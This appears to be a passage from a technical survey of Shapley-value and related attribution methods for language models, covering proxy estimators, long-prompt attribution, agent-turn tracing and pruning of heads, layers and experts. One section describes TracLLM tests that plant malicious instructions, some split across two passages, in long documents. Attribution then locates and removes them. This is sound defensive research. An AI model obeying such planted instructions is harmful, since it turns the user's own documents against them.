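In the clinic example, suppose the proxy correctly assigns 0.8 to C together with A or B, but assigns 0 instead of 0.2 to A or B without C. Its Shapley values for A, B and C are 0.133, 0.133 and 0.533. The residual is 0.2 for the coalitions A, B and AB, and zero for the rest, so its Shapley values are 0.067, 0.067 and −0.133. Adding the two sets of values gives the correct scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

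The residual still has to be sampled, but a better proxy leaves a smaller residual, so the correction adds less noise. Here the residual's maximum is 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the original values. The variance bound is proportional to the square of the maximum, so it falls by a factor of 16.

*PolySHAP* (2026) avoids the bias in a different way. It extends the KernelSHAP regression with terms for pairs, triples or larger sets of players, and divides each fitted interaction equally among its members. With the right weights, the best-fitting polynomial has exactly the same Shapley values as v, so the estimates become exact once the sample includes every coalition. But the regression needs more model calls than it has terms, and with 100 players, including every set of up to three takes 166,750 terms.

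### Why half of the expansion is irrelevant

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, found a way to leave out many of these terms. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which gives a coalition and its complement the same value, and an odd part, which gives them opposite values:

v_even(S) = (v(S) + v(N without S)) / 2, v_odd(S) = (v(S) − v(N without S)) / 2.

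The Shapley value depends only on the odd part of a game, because the even part contributes zero. In an even game, every coalition has the same value as its complement. If a player joins a coalition in one order, then in the reversed order it joins the complement of the enlarged coalition. Its contributions in the two orders therefore cancel, and its average over all orders is zero. The "never fails" game is even, so both words have a Shapley value of zero.

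The odd part of the Fourier expansion consists of the terms for sets with an odd number of players, so an estimator can ignore every set with an even number. This also explains why pairing coalitions with their complements works so well in KernelSHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the pairing splits the regression into separate odd and even problems, so errors in fitting the even part no longer affect the scores.

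Their estimator, OddSHAP, uses ProxySPEX to find the most important odd-sized sets and then runs a regression on those alone. With roughly 100 calls per player, the mean squared errors relative to Leverage SHAP were:

| Method | Film reviews (14 players) | Image classifier (16) | NHANES (79) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 8.1 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
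| Boosted trees, uncorrected | 4.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The last two columns are tabular datasets. In all four columns, the trees were less accurate than Leverage SHAP's additive model without the correction and more accurate with it. PolySHAP with triples had about the same error as Leverage SHAP on the film reviews and the image classifier, but on a house-price dataset with 15 features its error was about a thousandth as large. How much the extra terms help evidently depends on the game.

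An auditor who only needs Shapley values should therefore expect a smaller reduction in model calls than the tenfold one ProxySPEX achieved over SPEX. The relevant baseline is Leverage SHAP, whose squared error was about 2 to 11 times that of OddSHAP in these tests. The only language model tested was a small classifier with 14 players.

### Extending the correction to interactions

Shapley values hide effects like that of "never fails", so an auditor may also want scores for pairs or larger groups. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends RegressionMSR to such scores. Like RegressionMSR, the paper's method, ProxySHAP, computes the proxy's part exactly and estimates the residual.

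The method computes the exact part by adding up the contributions of the trees' leaves. Suppose a leaf predicts c and a coalition reaches it only if r particular players are present and l others are absent. Each of the r required players gets c × (r − 1)! × l! / (r + l)!, because that is the share of orders in which it completes the required group before any excluded player arrives. Each excluded player gets −c × r! × (l − 1)! / (r + l)!. Similar formulas cover interactions. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees, while reading off Fourier coefficients can take time proportional to 4^d for trees of depth d. Measured speedups ranged from 2 to more than 10,000 times, with one exception for very shallow trees. These formulas reduce the computation done after the model calls, but not the number of calls.

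Estimating the residual gets much harder as the interactions get larger. If the sampler draws coalition sizes uniformly and makes m calls, and the residual is never larger than R, the variance of the correction is at most of order

- R² × log n / m for a single player, and
- R² × nᵏ⁻¹ / m for an interaction of k players, where k is at least 2.

Thies and colleagues also construct games that reach these rates, so a better proof can't improve them for this estimator. With 100 players, 5,315 calls and residuals of up to 0.1, the exact formula behind the bound gives a maximum standard error of 0.004 for a single player, 0.02 for a pair and 0.10 for a triple. The noise in a triple's correction can therefore be as large as the largest residual. ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions to fit the proxy and to estimate the residual, so the bound doesn't strictly apply, but the experiments follow the same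 pattern.

They advise correcting the scores of single players, but correcting interactions only if there are fewer than 30 players or if the budget is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, which meant more than 10,000 calls in medium-sized games. Otherwise the auditor has to accept the proxy's bias, because correcting it would add more error than it removes.

ProxySHAP had lower error than earlier estimators across 54 datasets, often by orders of magnitude. Forty-six of the datasets are tabular and only one is text, the film reviews with 14 players. The three largest, with 1,024 to 1,776 players, explain models that are themselves boosted trees, which gives a proxy made of boosted trees an advantage. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the method also did well on other kinds of model, including vision transformers and graph networks. But those games were much smaller, so the method's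 success with more than 1,000 players doesn't show that it would work on a 1,000-token prompt.

The test closest to a large language model used CLIP, with about 60 to 72 image patches and words as players and between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. No exact scores were available, so Thies and colleagues ranked the players by importance and measured how the output changed as they inserted or deleted them in that order. Uncorrected ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX with the same number of calls. The correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower and did not improve its results.

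### Choosing coalitions one at a time

All of these methods choose their coalitions without using earlier results. *ShapleyOG* (2026) notes that the usual sampling schemes distinguish coalitions only by size, if at all, so they treat an irrelevant sentence and a decisive one alike.

Rundel and colleagues use as their proxy a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty along with each prediction. After every call, their method next evaluates the coalition that would most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. The estimates become exact once it has evaluated every coalition, so they need no correction. In games with 8 to 101 players, the method was more accurate than existing estimators when only a small number of calls was allowed. *ShapleyOG* combines this approach with the restriction to odd functions.

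The calls have to run one after another, so extra chips don't shorten the wait as they do for SPEX. The wait is reasonable when each evaluation is expensive, such as when an agent has to repeat a whole task at about $1 a run.

### Testing the assumption on held-out masks

The bounds for sampling estimators hold for every value function with a limited range. An uncorrected proxy has no such guarantee, and it can be accurate with far fewer calls only if the value function has the structure the proxy assumes. The auditor can test whether the proxy is accurate by running the large model on new masks and comparing the results with the proxy's predictions. Butler and colleagues used 1,000 test masks per input. For the 100-block prompt, that would take another 7 chip-hours, nearly as much as the smallest ProxySPEX budget.

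A good test result can even provide a guarantee for the Shapley values, if the test masks have the right sizes. By additivity, the error in each score is the Shapley value of the residual. Suppose the auditor draws each test mask by picking a size uniformly from 0 to n and then a random coalition of that size, and let e be the root-mean-square residual over all such masks. The variance formula from Thies and colleagues, combined with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then implies

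|φᵢ(v) − φᵢ(v̂)| ≤ e × √(2 × (n + 1) × Hₙ / n),

where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 100 players the square root is 3.2. If the values have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the proxy's R² is 0.75, then e is 0.05 and a score could be off by 0.16. The average score is only 0.01 if the full prompt raises a probability from 0 to 1. The actual error is usually smaller, because residuals of opposite sign cancel, but an R² that looks respectable guarantees little about individual scores.

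The tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX drew their masks uniformly from all coalitions. With 100 players, 99.8% of such masks keep between 35 and 65 players. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same weight, so more than two-thirds of its weight is on sizes outside that range, which these tests almost never include.

Suppose a prompt contains a ten-token phrase that changes the answer only when all ten tokens are present. A mask drawn uniformly at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping the whole phrase, so there is a 38% chance that none of 1,000 test masks contains it. A proxy that ignored the phrase would get an almost perfect R², even though the phrase decides the answer to the original prompt. If mask sizes are drawn uniformly instead, one mask in 11 contains the whole phrase. Comparing the proxy's prediction for the full prompt with the real value would also expose the error,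 and takes only one model call.

Testing a proxy on a finite set of held-out masks cannot rule out an effect that appears in rarer combinations. It also cannot show whether the model treats a prompt full of gaps the way it treats ordinary text, because the test prompts have the same kind of gaps as the prompts used to fit the proxy. Each test covers only one prompt and one model. High faithfulness on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is no evidence that a frontier model's value function is equally sparse, so the auditor needs new test calls for every explanation.

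## Attributing an answer to parts of a long prompt

A proxy model has to learn the value function of each prompt from scratch, and a long prompt can contain thousands of sentences. Most methods designed for long prompts use fewer calls by not scoring every sentence. Others learn from many prompts in advance or estimate leave-one-out scores instead of Shapley values.

### Scoring large blocks first

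Most passages in a long prompt have little to do with any one answer, so a method can score large blocks first and then score the parts of only the important ones. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) was early to do this with Shapley values. It estimates a score for each document by permutation sampling and keeps the documents whose scores exceed a threshold. It then does the same for the sentences in those documents, and for the words in the highest-scoring sentences.

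TextGenSHAP also saves time when the model generates an answer for each coalition. Many coalitions produce the same answer as an earlier one, so TextGenSHAP keeps a tree of earlier answers and checks in a single decoding step whether the model would write one of them again. If not, the model generates the answer token by token.

With ten documents and 100 orders, ordinary permutation sampling over the tokens took 20.3 hours on T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. Refining only the important blocks reduced this to 2–4.8 hours, depending on the thresholds, and the answer tree reduced it further to 1.1–4.2 hours. Enouen and colleagues used the method on longer inputs of up to 20,000 tokens.

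The evidence that the scores are accurate is indirect. When Enouen and colleagues used them to re-rank retrieved documents for Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, the area under the recall curve rose from 84.2 to 88.5. Ranking by attention weights, which requires no sampling, reached 88.4.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, describe a more general version called MExGen. It splits the prompt into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words, and refines only the highest-scoring parts. At each level, the auditor can choose among three scoring methods whose number of calls grows only linearly with the number of parts:

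- leave-one-out;
- C-LIME, a linear regression on five or ten reduced prompts per part, each with only a few parts missing;
- L-SHAP, a version of the Shapley value that considers only coalitions of neighbouring parts, and so doesn't test how distant passages combine.

MExGen also works with interfaces that return only text, by measuring how similar each new answer is to the original. In tests on summarisation and question answering, its scores were better than the alternatives at identifying the parts of the prompt that most affected the output. Those alternatives included explanations that models such as DeepSeek-V3 gave of their own answers.

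### Searching a tree of passages

A fixed threshold may keep many blocks or very few. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, instead fix the number of passages to find, K, and search for them by repeated halving:

1. Split the prompt in half, then split the halves, until there are more than K groups.
2. Estimate a score for each group, for example its Shapley value with the groups as players.
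3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and delete the rest from the prompt.
4. Split each remaining group in half and return to step 2, until every group is a single passage.

The search scores at most 2K groups per round, and the prompt gets shorter each round. Suppose K is 5 and a 100,000-token prompt has 4,000 sentences. With 20 orders per round, the search takes ten rounds and about 1,800 calls, most of them on short prompts. On the model with 50 billion active parameters from the earlier budget, those calls take about 1.3 chip-hours, excluding attention. Scoring every sentence with the same 20 orders would take 278 chip-hours.

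Wang and colleagues tested the method by planting malicious instructions in long documents and checking whether it could find them. In one test, they inserted the same instruction five times into documents averaging 11,000 words and divided the text into 100-word passages. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One of the methods they compared was ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which fits a linear regression to randomly reduced prompts. Each method named the five passages it considered most important:

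| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| ContextCite, 500 reduced prompts | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

TracLLM was as accurate as Shapley sampling with 20 orders and took about a fifth of the time. In a timing test on a single 40,000-word prompt, Shapley sampling took 18 times as long as TracLLM. Leave-one-out did badly because the instruction appeared five times, so removing one copy left four others.

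This test was easy in one respect, because any copy of the instruction was enough to produce the malicious answer. Running the model on each passage alone therefore found the copies in four seconds, as the second row shows. In a harder test with GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues split the attack into two passages that worked only together. Recall then fell to 0.14 when passages were tested alone, while TracLLM reached 0.95.

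Removing the passages TracLLM had found cut the attack's success rate from 96% to 2% in a test with three planted instructions in documents averaging 18,000 words. If there may be more than K such passages, the auditor can remove the first K and repeat the search until the answer changes. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.1 searches on average.

For each group, TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of the marginal contributions, on the grounds that a passage often has an effect only when other evidence is already present. It then takes the highest score from this method, leave-one-out and the single-passage test, so its final scores are not Shapley values. In the clinic example, averaging the top 20% would give sentences A and B about 0.7 each and C 0.6, although their Shapley values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. These scores add up to 2, while the three sentences together raise the probability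 by only 0.8. Such scores can help an auditor find relevant passages, but they don't measure how much credit each one deserves.

### What the search guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds every responsible passage under these assumptions:

- The scores are Shapley values, with a value of 1 if the model gives the original answer and 0 if not.
- There is a fixed set of responsible passages, and the model gives the answer either exactly when all of them are present or exactly when at least one is.
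- K is at least as large as the number of passages in this set.

Under these conditions, all groups that contain a responsible passage share the credit equally, and every other group scores zero. At most K groups have a positive score, so the search never deletes a group that contains a responsible passage. The argument requires exact scores, but the experiments used estimates from 20 orders. The clinic example doesn't meet the second condition, because the answer depends on C together with either A or B.

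If K is too small, the search can delete evidence that matters only in combination with other evidence. Suppose an answer requires ten facts, spread across all eight first-round groups, and K is 5. Each group scores 1/8, so the search drops three arbitrarily. The remaining five can't produce the answer, so every later score is zero and the final choice of passages is also arbitrary.

Grouping can also hide an interaction when K is large enough. Suppose sentence A says Maria takes warfarin, C states the clinic's rule, and a third sentence, D, says outright that the clinic has postponed the operation. If A and D are in one block and C is in another, C adds nothing, because the rule is useless without the first block, and when that block is present, D already gives the answer. C scores zero and the search may discard it, although C would matter if A were present without D. With sentences as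 players and the values used earlier, C's Shapley value is 0.1.

Even a block that survives may have a different score from the sum of its sentences' scores. In the original clinic example, the Shapley values of A and B add up to 0.4, the same as C's value. If A and B form one block, its Shapley value is 0.5 and C's falls to 0.3. A block scores zero if one of its sentences supports the answer and another opposes it equally strongly.

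An auditor can reduce these risks by starting with smaller blocks, keeping more of them, or repeating the search with the text divided differently. The auditor can also remove the passages the search found, as in the tests above, and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, either the text the search discarded contains enough evidence to produce the answer, or the model can answer without any of the text.

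### Fitting a sparse linear model

ContextCite scores all passages without filtering them first. It assumes that only a few sources (usually sentences) have a substantial effect. It runs the model on random coalitions that keep each source with probability one half, and records the log-odds of the original answer. It then uses LASSO, a sparse regression, to predict these log-odds from the sources present, and takes the coefficients as the scores.

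By default, the method uses 64 reduced prompts, regardless of the number of sources. That can be enough because, under suitable conditions, the number of samples needed to find k important sources among n grows roughly as k × log n. On the 100,000-token prompt, 64 calls to the same model would take less than half a chip-hour.

Because all coalitions are drawn with equal probability, the best additive fit without the LASSO penalty approaches the Banzhaf values of the log-odds, rather than their Shapley values, as the sample grows. If an answer needs four passages together, on average only four of the 64 prompts contain all of them. An additive model also has to spread their joint effect over separate scores. SPEX and ProxySPEX were designed to overcome this limitation.

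The test on planted instructions suggests that 64 prompts are sometimes too few. Wang and colleagues ran ContextCite with 500 prompts to match TracLLM's running time, and its precision still ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 on the three sets of long documents, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for TracLLM.

### Learning from attention weights

ContextCite needs new model calls for every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid most of them by training a predictor once and applying it to later prompts. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much information each attention head takes from each earlier token. A simple average of these weights is an unreliable guide to what influenced an answer, because different heads do different jobs. AT2 therefore learns how far to rely on each head:

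1. Collect 2,000 example prompts with the model's answers, and run the model on 32 randomly reduced versions of each prompt.
2. For every source and every head, add up the attention to the source's tokens and average it over the tokens of the answer.
3. Learn one coefficient per head, so that the weighted sums of attention predict how the reduced prompts change the probability of the answer.
4. For a new prompt, multiply its attention weights by the learned coefficients and add them up.

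Step 1 takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, attributing an answer takes less than half the time of a single forward pass, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights. Including the training, this takes less compute than making 32 new calls per answer once there are more than about 2,000 answers to explain.

On a frontier model, the compute needed would depend heavily on the length of the training prompts. With 50 billion active parameters, 64,000 passes take about 4 chip-hours if each prompt has 1,000 tokens, but 18 chip-days if each has 100,000. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that coefficients learned on a general dataset worked about as well as coefficients learned on the task in question. That finding doesn't establish whether coefficients learned on short prompts also work on very long ones.

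"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tested AT2 on models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, including a reasoning model whose answers were traced back to its intermediate steps. The paper measured how much the log-probability of the answer fell when the five highest-scoring sources were removed, and compared the predicted and actual effects of random removals. AT2 did about as well as a regression fitted to many reduced versions of the same prompt, and clearly better than averaging the attention weights.

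AT2, like ContextCite, gives each source a single score, so it can't represent interactions between sources. It also has no error guarantee, and an auditor needs access to the model's internals to use it. Newer architectures may make it harder to apply. Much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attention goes to compressed entries, so the weights can't be assigned directly to single tokens. Most of Kimi K3's layers don't compute a separate attention weight for every pair of tokens.

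### Training a cheap value function

*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Shapley value but replaces the language model with a value function that takes much less compute. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A network with 3 million parameters then processes each sentence together with the question, adds up the results for the sentences in a coalition, and converts the sum into the coalition's value. Permutation sampling estimates each sentence's Shapley value under this network.

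If the small network's values are never off by more than ε_approx and always lie between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every score after M orders is at most

B × √(2 ln(2n/δ) / M) + 2 × ε_approx.

The first term is the sampling error, and the second is the training error. With ten sentences, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and the default 50 orders, the first term alone is 0.49. Sampling more orders takes very little compute with such a small network, and using 5,000 would reduce the first term to 0.05.

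More sampling does not reduce the training error. This is the largest error over all 2ⁿ coalitions, so an auditor can't measure it directly for a long prompt. The factor of 2 arises because a marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values, which could be wrong in opposite directions.

Unlike the value functions discussed so far, this one was meant for choosing which sentences to keep before sending the prompt to a model. Chen and colleagues trained it on human judgements of which sentences support the correct answer, not on a language model's outputs. The scores for a given question and text are therefore the same whichever model receives the prompt, so they can't show why a particular model gave a particular answer. To explain that, an auditor would have to train the network on coalition values from the model itself, which requires running the model on those coalitions.

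On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several facts, the method ranked a supporting sentence above an irrelevant one 95% of the time, compared with 77% for a standard ranking model. On HotpotQA, the ranking model did better, with 86% to the method's 78%. Because of sampling error, the estimated Shapley values needed about 400 orders, eight times the default, before they recovered more supporting sentences on average than exact leave-one-out scores.

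### Estimating every leave-one-out score at once

Leave-one-out is the cheapest of the exact scores, at n + 1 calls, but even that is a lot for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of calls needn't depend on n. If the model meets a condition called stability, their algorithm estimates all n leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, using on the order of

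√log(1/ε) / ε

evaluations. Leaving out constants, that is about 215 for ε = 0.01, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a million.

The algorithm has to be able to remove a token gradually. Each token i has a weight wᵢ, which is 0 when the token is fully present and 1 when the model ignores it. For weights in between, the program partly masks attention to the token. This makes the value v a smooth function of the weights, so a Taylor series can approximate it near the full prompt, where every weight is 0. The first-order terms describe each token's separate effect, the second-order terms describe curvature and interactions between pairs, and so on.

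Stability means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Let T⁽ʳ⁾ be the table of all coefficients of order r, and let its size be the square root of the sum of their squares. The function is stable if, for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1,

size of T⁽ʳ⁾ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ,

where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. With B = 4, each further order has a limit four times smaller. About log₄(1/ε) orders are then enough, or three for ε = 1/64. The condition also limits how many tokens can matter. The squares of all the first-order effects have a bounded sum, so a longer prompt can't contain ever more tokens with large effects.

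The table of order r has nʳ entries, far too many to calculate, so the algorithm estimates only the parts it needs:

1. Calculate the gradient of v at the full prompt, which gives the first-order effect of every token exactly.
2. Draw a random direction, meaning a random complex number for each token, and calculate how the gradient changes along it. This gives a noisy estimate of the higher-order terms for every token at once.
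3. Repeat with new directions and average the results, leaving out the most extreme ones.
4. Identify the tokens whose estimates are noisiest, and measure their leave-one-out values directly.

The gradient matters because it contains n numbers, one for each token, and computing it takes only a few times as much work as computing v. To see the difference it makes, take the second-order term for token i, which is the diagonal entry Tᵢᵢ of the table T. If g is the random direction and ḡᵢ the complex conjugate of its i-th entry, two estimates with the correct average are

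½ × (gᵀTg) × ḡᵢ² without the gradient, and (Tg)ᵢ × ḡᵢ with it.

The first estimate includes noise from every pair of tokens in the prompt. The second uses only row i of the table, so its noise comes only from pairs that include token i. Summed over all tokens, the second estimate's squared noise is bounded by the squared size of T, which stability limits. So only about 1/ε tokens can have squared noise above ε, and step 4 measures those directly. For the rest, about 1/ε random directions are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. Without the gradient, any token's estimate could be as noisy as the whole table allows, and the number of evaluations would grow as log(n)/ε².

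Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If every query returns the value, the gradient and any number of the gradient's derivatives along a chosen direction, any algorithm needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε queries, or n if that is smaller. The proof uses functions with only second-order terms, whose leave-one-out values are the diagonal of a hidden random matrix. Each query gives the matrix's product with at most two vectors, so after too few queries, much of the diagonal is still random. The bound doesn't rule out faster algorithms that use the network's structure in some other way.

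These results give the growth rate of the number of evaluations, but the constants are large. With the proof's constants, ε = 1/64 and δ = 0.05 require about 41,000 evaluations, most of which take several times as much compute as a forward pass. For shorter prompts, the algorithm simply removes each token in turn. Fewer evaluations may be enough in practice, as with the other worst-case bounds.

The only test so far is very small. Liaw and colleagues gave the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 a prompt of 12 paragraphs, one of which contained the answer. They measured that paragraph directly and estimated the others from eight random directions. The estimated coefficients shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires, and using the gradient made the estimates less variable. They acknowledge that removing each paragraph in turn might have been faster. They describe the experiment as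 a proof of concept and note that stability depends on how the program masks tokens.

The guarantee covers only leave-one-out values, and extending it to Shapley values would be difficult. Leave-one-out changes a single weight, so the prompt stays close to the point where the Taylor series is accurate. Shapley values also depend on coalitions with most of the text missing, which are much further from that point. The bound on the truncation error is proportional to α(4 × √k), where k is the number of removed tokens, so it rises from α(4) for one token to about α(89) for 500. In the functions used for the lower bound, α(B) = B²/16, so the error bound would be 500 times larger for 500 tokens than for one. Computing leave-one-out values faster also doesn't change what they measure, so redundant passages still score zero.

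### Tracing an answer through turns and tool calls

In a long conversation, much of the text in the model's context is its own earlier output. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. This claim rests on an earlier message in which the assistant decided that the customer was eligible, based on the customer's health reason and an insurance record from a tool. When Tang and colleagues scored the whole conversation at once, a tool result confirming the cancellation received the highest score, although it contains nothing about insurance.

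The cause is similar to the problem with fixed reasoning steps. Once an intermediate message has restated a fact, the model can rely on that message and pay little attention to the original source. Tokengeist therefore traces the answer backwards one step at a time:

1. Score all earlier turns for their influence on the claim, using any existing attribution method, and keep the top three.
2. If a turn came from the user or the system prompt, stop there.
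3. If it is a tool result, go to the assistant turn that called the tool.
4. If it is an assistant turn, treat it as the new text to explain and return to step 1, up to a depth of eight.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,970 claims from 685 conversations in which assistants used tools. On the harder of the two datasets, attention-based methods found 18% of the original sources on average when they scored the whole conversation at once, and 87% when they worked step by step. With simple text similarity instead of attention, working step by step raised the share from 40% to 77%. But text similarity rarely identified the right path. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for the links between turns was 15%, compared with 63% for the best combination of model and attention method.

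In the worst case, following three turns at each of eight levels takes thousands of attribution calls. In practice, the method doesn't expand the same turn twice, so the number of calls depends on the number of turns in the conversation, which averaged 27 in the harder dataset. With an attention-based method, each turn takes about one forward pass.

The models that computed the scores had only about 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the harder dataset, GPT-4.1 had written most of the assistant turns being explained, so the scores describe how a small model processes the conversation, not how GPT-4.1 produced those turns. The improvement was similar when the small models explained their own messages. Language models also wrote the reference answers, and people checked only a sample. Agreement with these answers shows that a method found where the information came from, not that removing the source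 would have changed the agent's behaviour.

Testing that requires running the agent again, but the trace can reduce the number of runs. If it leads back to three user messages or tool results, computing their exact Shapley values takes only eight runs, one for each coalition of the three, with the rest of the original input kept in place. At the roughly $1 per task quoted earlier, that would cost about $8.

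## Attributing behaviour to heads, neurons and weights

Scores for passages and messages show which text an answer depends on. An auditor can also treat the network's internal components as the players, to find out which of them turned that text into the answer. These components may be whole layers, attention heads, neurons or single weights.

### How to remove part of a network

Deleting a sentence leaves a shorter prompt, but a network can't run with a gap in it, because later layers need an input from every component. Removing a component therefore means overwriting its output during the forward pass. Researchers mostly use one of three replacements:

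- zero;
- the component's average output over many inputs;
- the component's output on a different input, called the counterfactual. This is activation patching.

Each way of replacing a component's output defines a different game. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every input, and later layers rely on that constant. Setting it to zero may ruin the answer, and the neuron would then get a high score. Replacing it with its average output, or patching in its output from another input, changes nothing because both values are also 5, so the neuron scores zero.

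With patching, the scores also depend on which counterfactual prompt the auditor chooses, because patching explains the difference between the model's answers to the original prompt and the counterfactual. In the clinic example, an auditor could patch in activations from a prompt in which Maria takes paracetamol instead of warfarin. A head that only processes the clinic's rule does the same thing in both prompts, so it gets no credit, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

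A component contributes to many answers, so most studies use the model's accuracy or loss on a dataset as the value function. Each evaluation then takes one forward pass per example.

### Neuron Shapley

Of these Shapley studies, *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) has the most players. It scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a convolutional image classifier. Each filter detects one pattern anywhere in an image. Ghorbani and Zou removed a filter by fixing its output at its average, and used accuracy on a batch of images as the value.

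They combined permutation sampling with two shortcuts. The first is truncation. The program removes filters from the full network in random order. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, it records a contribution of zero for the remaining filters, because the network has already stopped working.

The second shortcut scores filters only accurately enough to identify the top 100. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, which means finding the best of many options in few trials. The program keeps a confidence interval for each filter's score and continues sampling only the filters whose interval contains the 100th-largest estimate, since the others are clearly inside or outside the top 100.

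On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter, while the bandit method needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. Truncation saved about another factor of ten. The two sets of scores agreed closely, with an R² of 0.975.

Removing the ten highest-scoring filters reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

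With both shortcuts, the method takes very roughly 1,000 evaluations per player. For the 7,808 attention heads of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that would take about 23 chip-days if each evaluation used one 1,000-token prompt, or six chip-years if each were averaged over 100 such prompts.

### Layers and experts as players

Studies of language models have mostly limited the number of players by using larger components. The largest model in these studies is Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) examined in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*. Each of its 80 transformer layers contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, so the game has 160 players.

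Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi removed at most four layers at once, always adjacent ones, which left about 630 reduced models to test instead of 2¹⁶⁰. On average over six question-answering datasets, three layers near the start of the network received 37% of the total credit. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the top three received 29%. Removing just one of these layers could reduce the model to guessing, while removing one of the others usually made little difference.

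Because the study removes at most four layers at a time, these scores are closer to leave-one-out than to Shapley values. It covers only four of the 160 coalition sizes that a layer can join, which carry 2.5% of the Shapley value's weight. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model with many layers missing guesses at random, so the omitted contributions are close to zero and the ranking stays the same. But since most single layers hardly matter, the model may still work with five or ten of them missing, and the scores would not reflect redundancy among those layers.

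Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, use a sliding window instead. They score each layer by computing its exact Shapley value in a game with its four nearest neighbours, leaving all other layers in place. For the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B, this requires evaluating 512 subsets rather than 4.3 billion.

The scores determined how many weights to remove from each layer. With 70% of the weights removed, LLaMA-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.1, compared with 18.4 when every layer lost the same share. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the perplexities were 11.1 and 13.7, respectively. The scores are useful for pruning, although they cannot detect interactions between distant layers.

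The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are another natural set of players. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Important Experts for Mixture-of-Experts Models Pruning Through a Theoretical Perspective*, estimate their Shapley values by sampling orders in which to remove them. They stop each order when too few experts remain for the model to work, and they give subsets that the router favours a higher chance of being sampled. When they removed a quarter of the experts from the 57-billion-parameter Qwen2-57B-A14B, perplexity rose by 0.92 and the model kept more than 96% of its average accuracy.

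*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) needs less compute and never removes an expert. It runs the model normally on a small dataset, counts how often the router picks each combination of experts, and uses that count as the combination's value. To estimate a combination's value without one of its experts, it counts how many of the observed combinations contain the other experts and scales this number down.

The counting adds almost no computation to running the model, so the method could work at any size. Zhang tested it on models of up to about 30 billion parameters and says it isn't meant to recover exact Shapley values. Its game is defined over the router's choices, so an expert can score highly because the router often picks it, even if its output rarely affects the answer.

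### Pruning attention heads with ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX can also use internal components as players. Butler and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They scored the heads of three neighbouring layers at a time, so each group had 96 players, and left the rest of the network intact. They did this for the first three layers, three in the middle and the last three.

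For each subset of heads, the program set the outputs of the missing heads to zero and scaled up the others to compensate. If half of a layer's heads remained, it doubled their output. The value of a subset was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. Evaluating one subset took about 1.7 seconds on an H100 chip, so the 5,000 random subsets took about two and a half hours.

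Butler and colleagues fitted ProxySPEX and LASSO to the same 5,000 results. For each number of heads to keep, they then looked for the subset with the highest predicted accuracy. As a third method, they drew 5,000 random subsets of the required size and kept the one with the highest measured accuracy.

On the other 111 questions, pruning with ProxySPEX gave the highest accuracy in all three groups of layers and at every pruning level. Interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in the later layers, which helps explain why an additive model did worse. With only 111 questions, the standard error at 70% accuracy is about 4 percentage points, so small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

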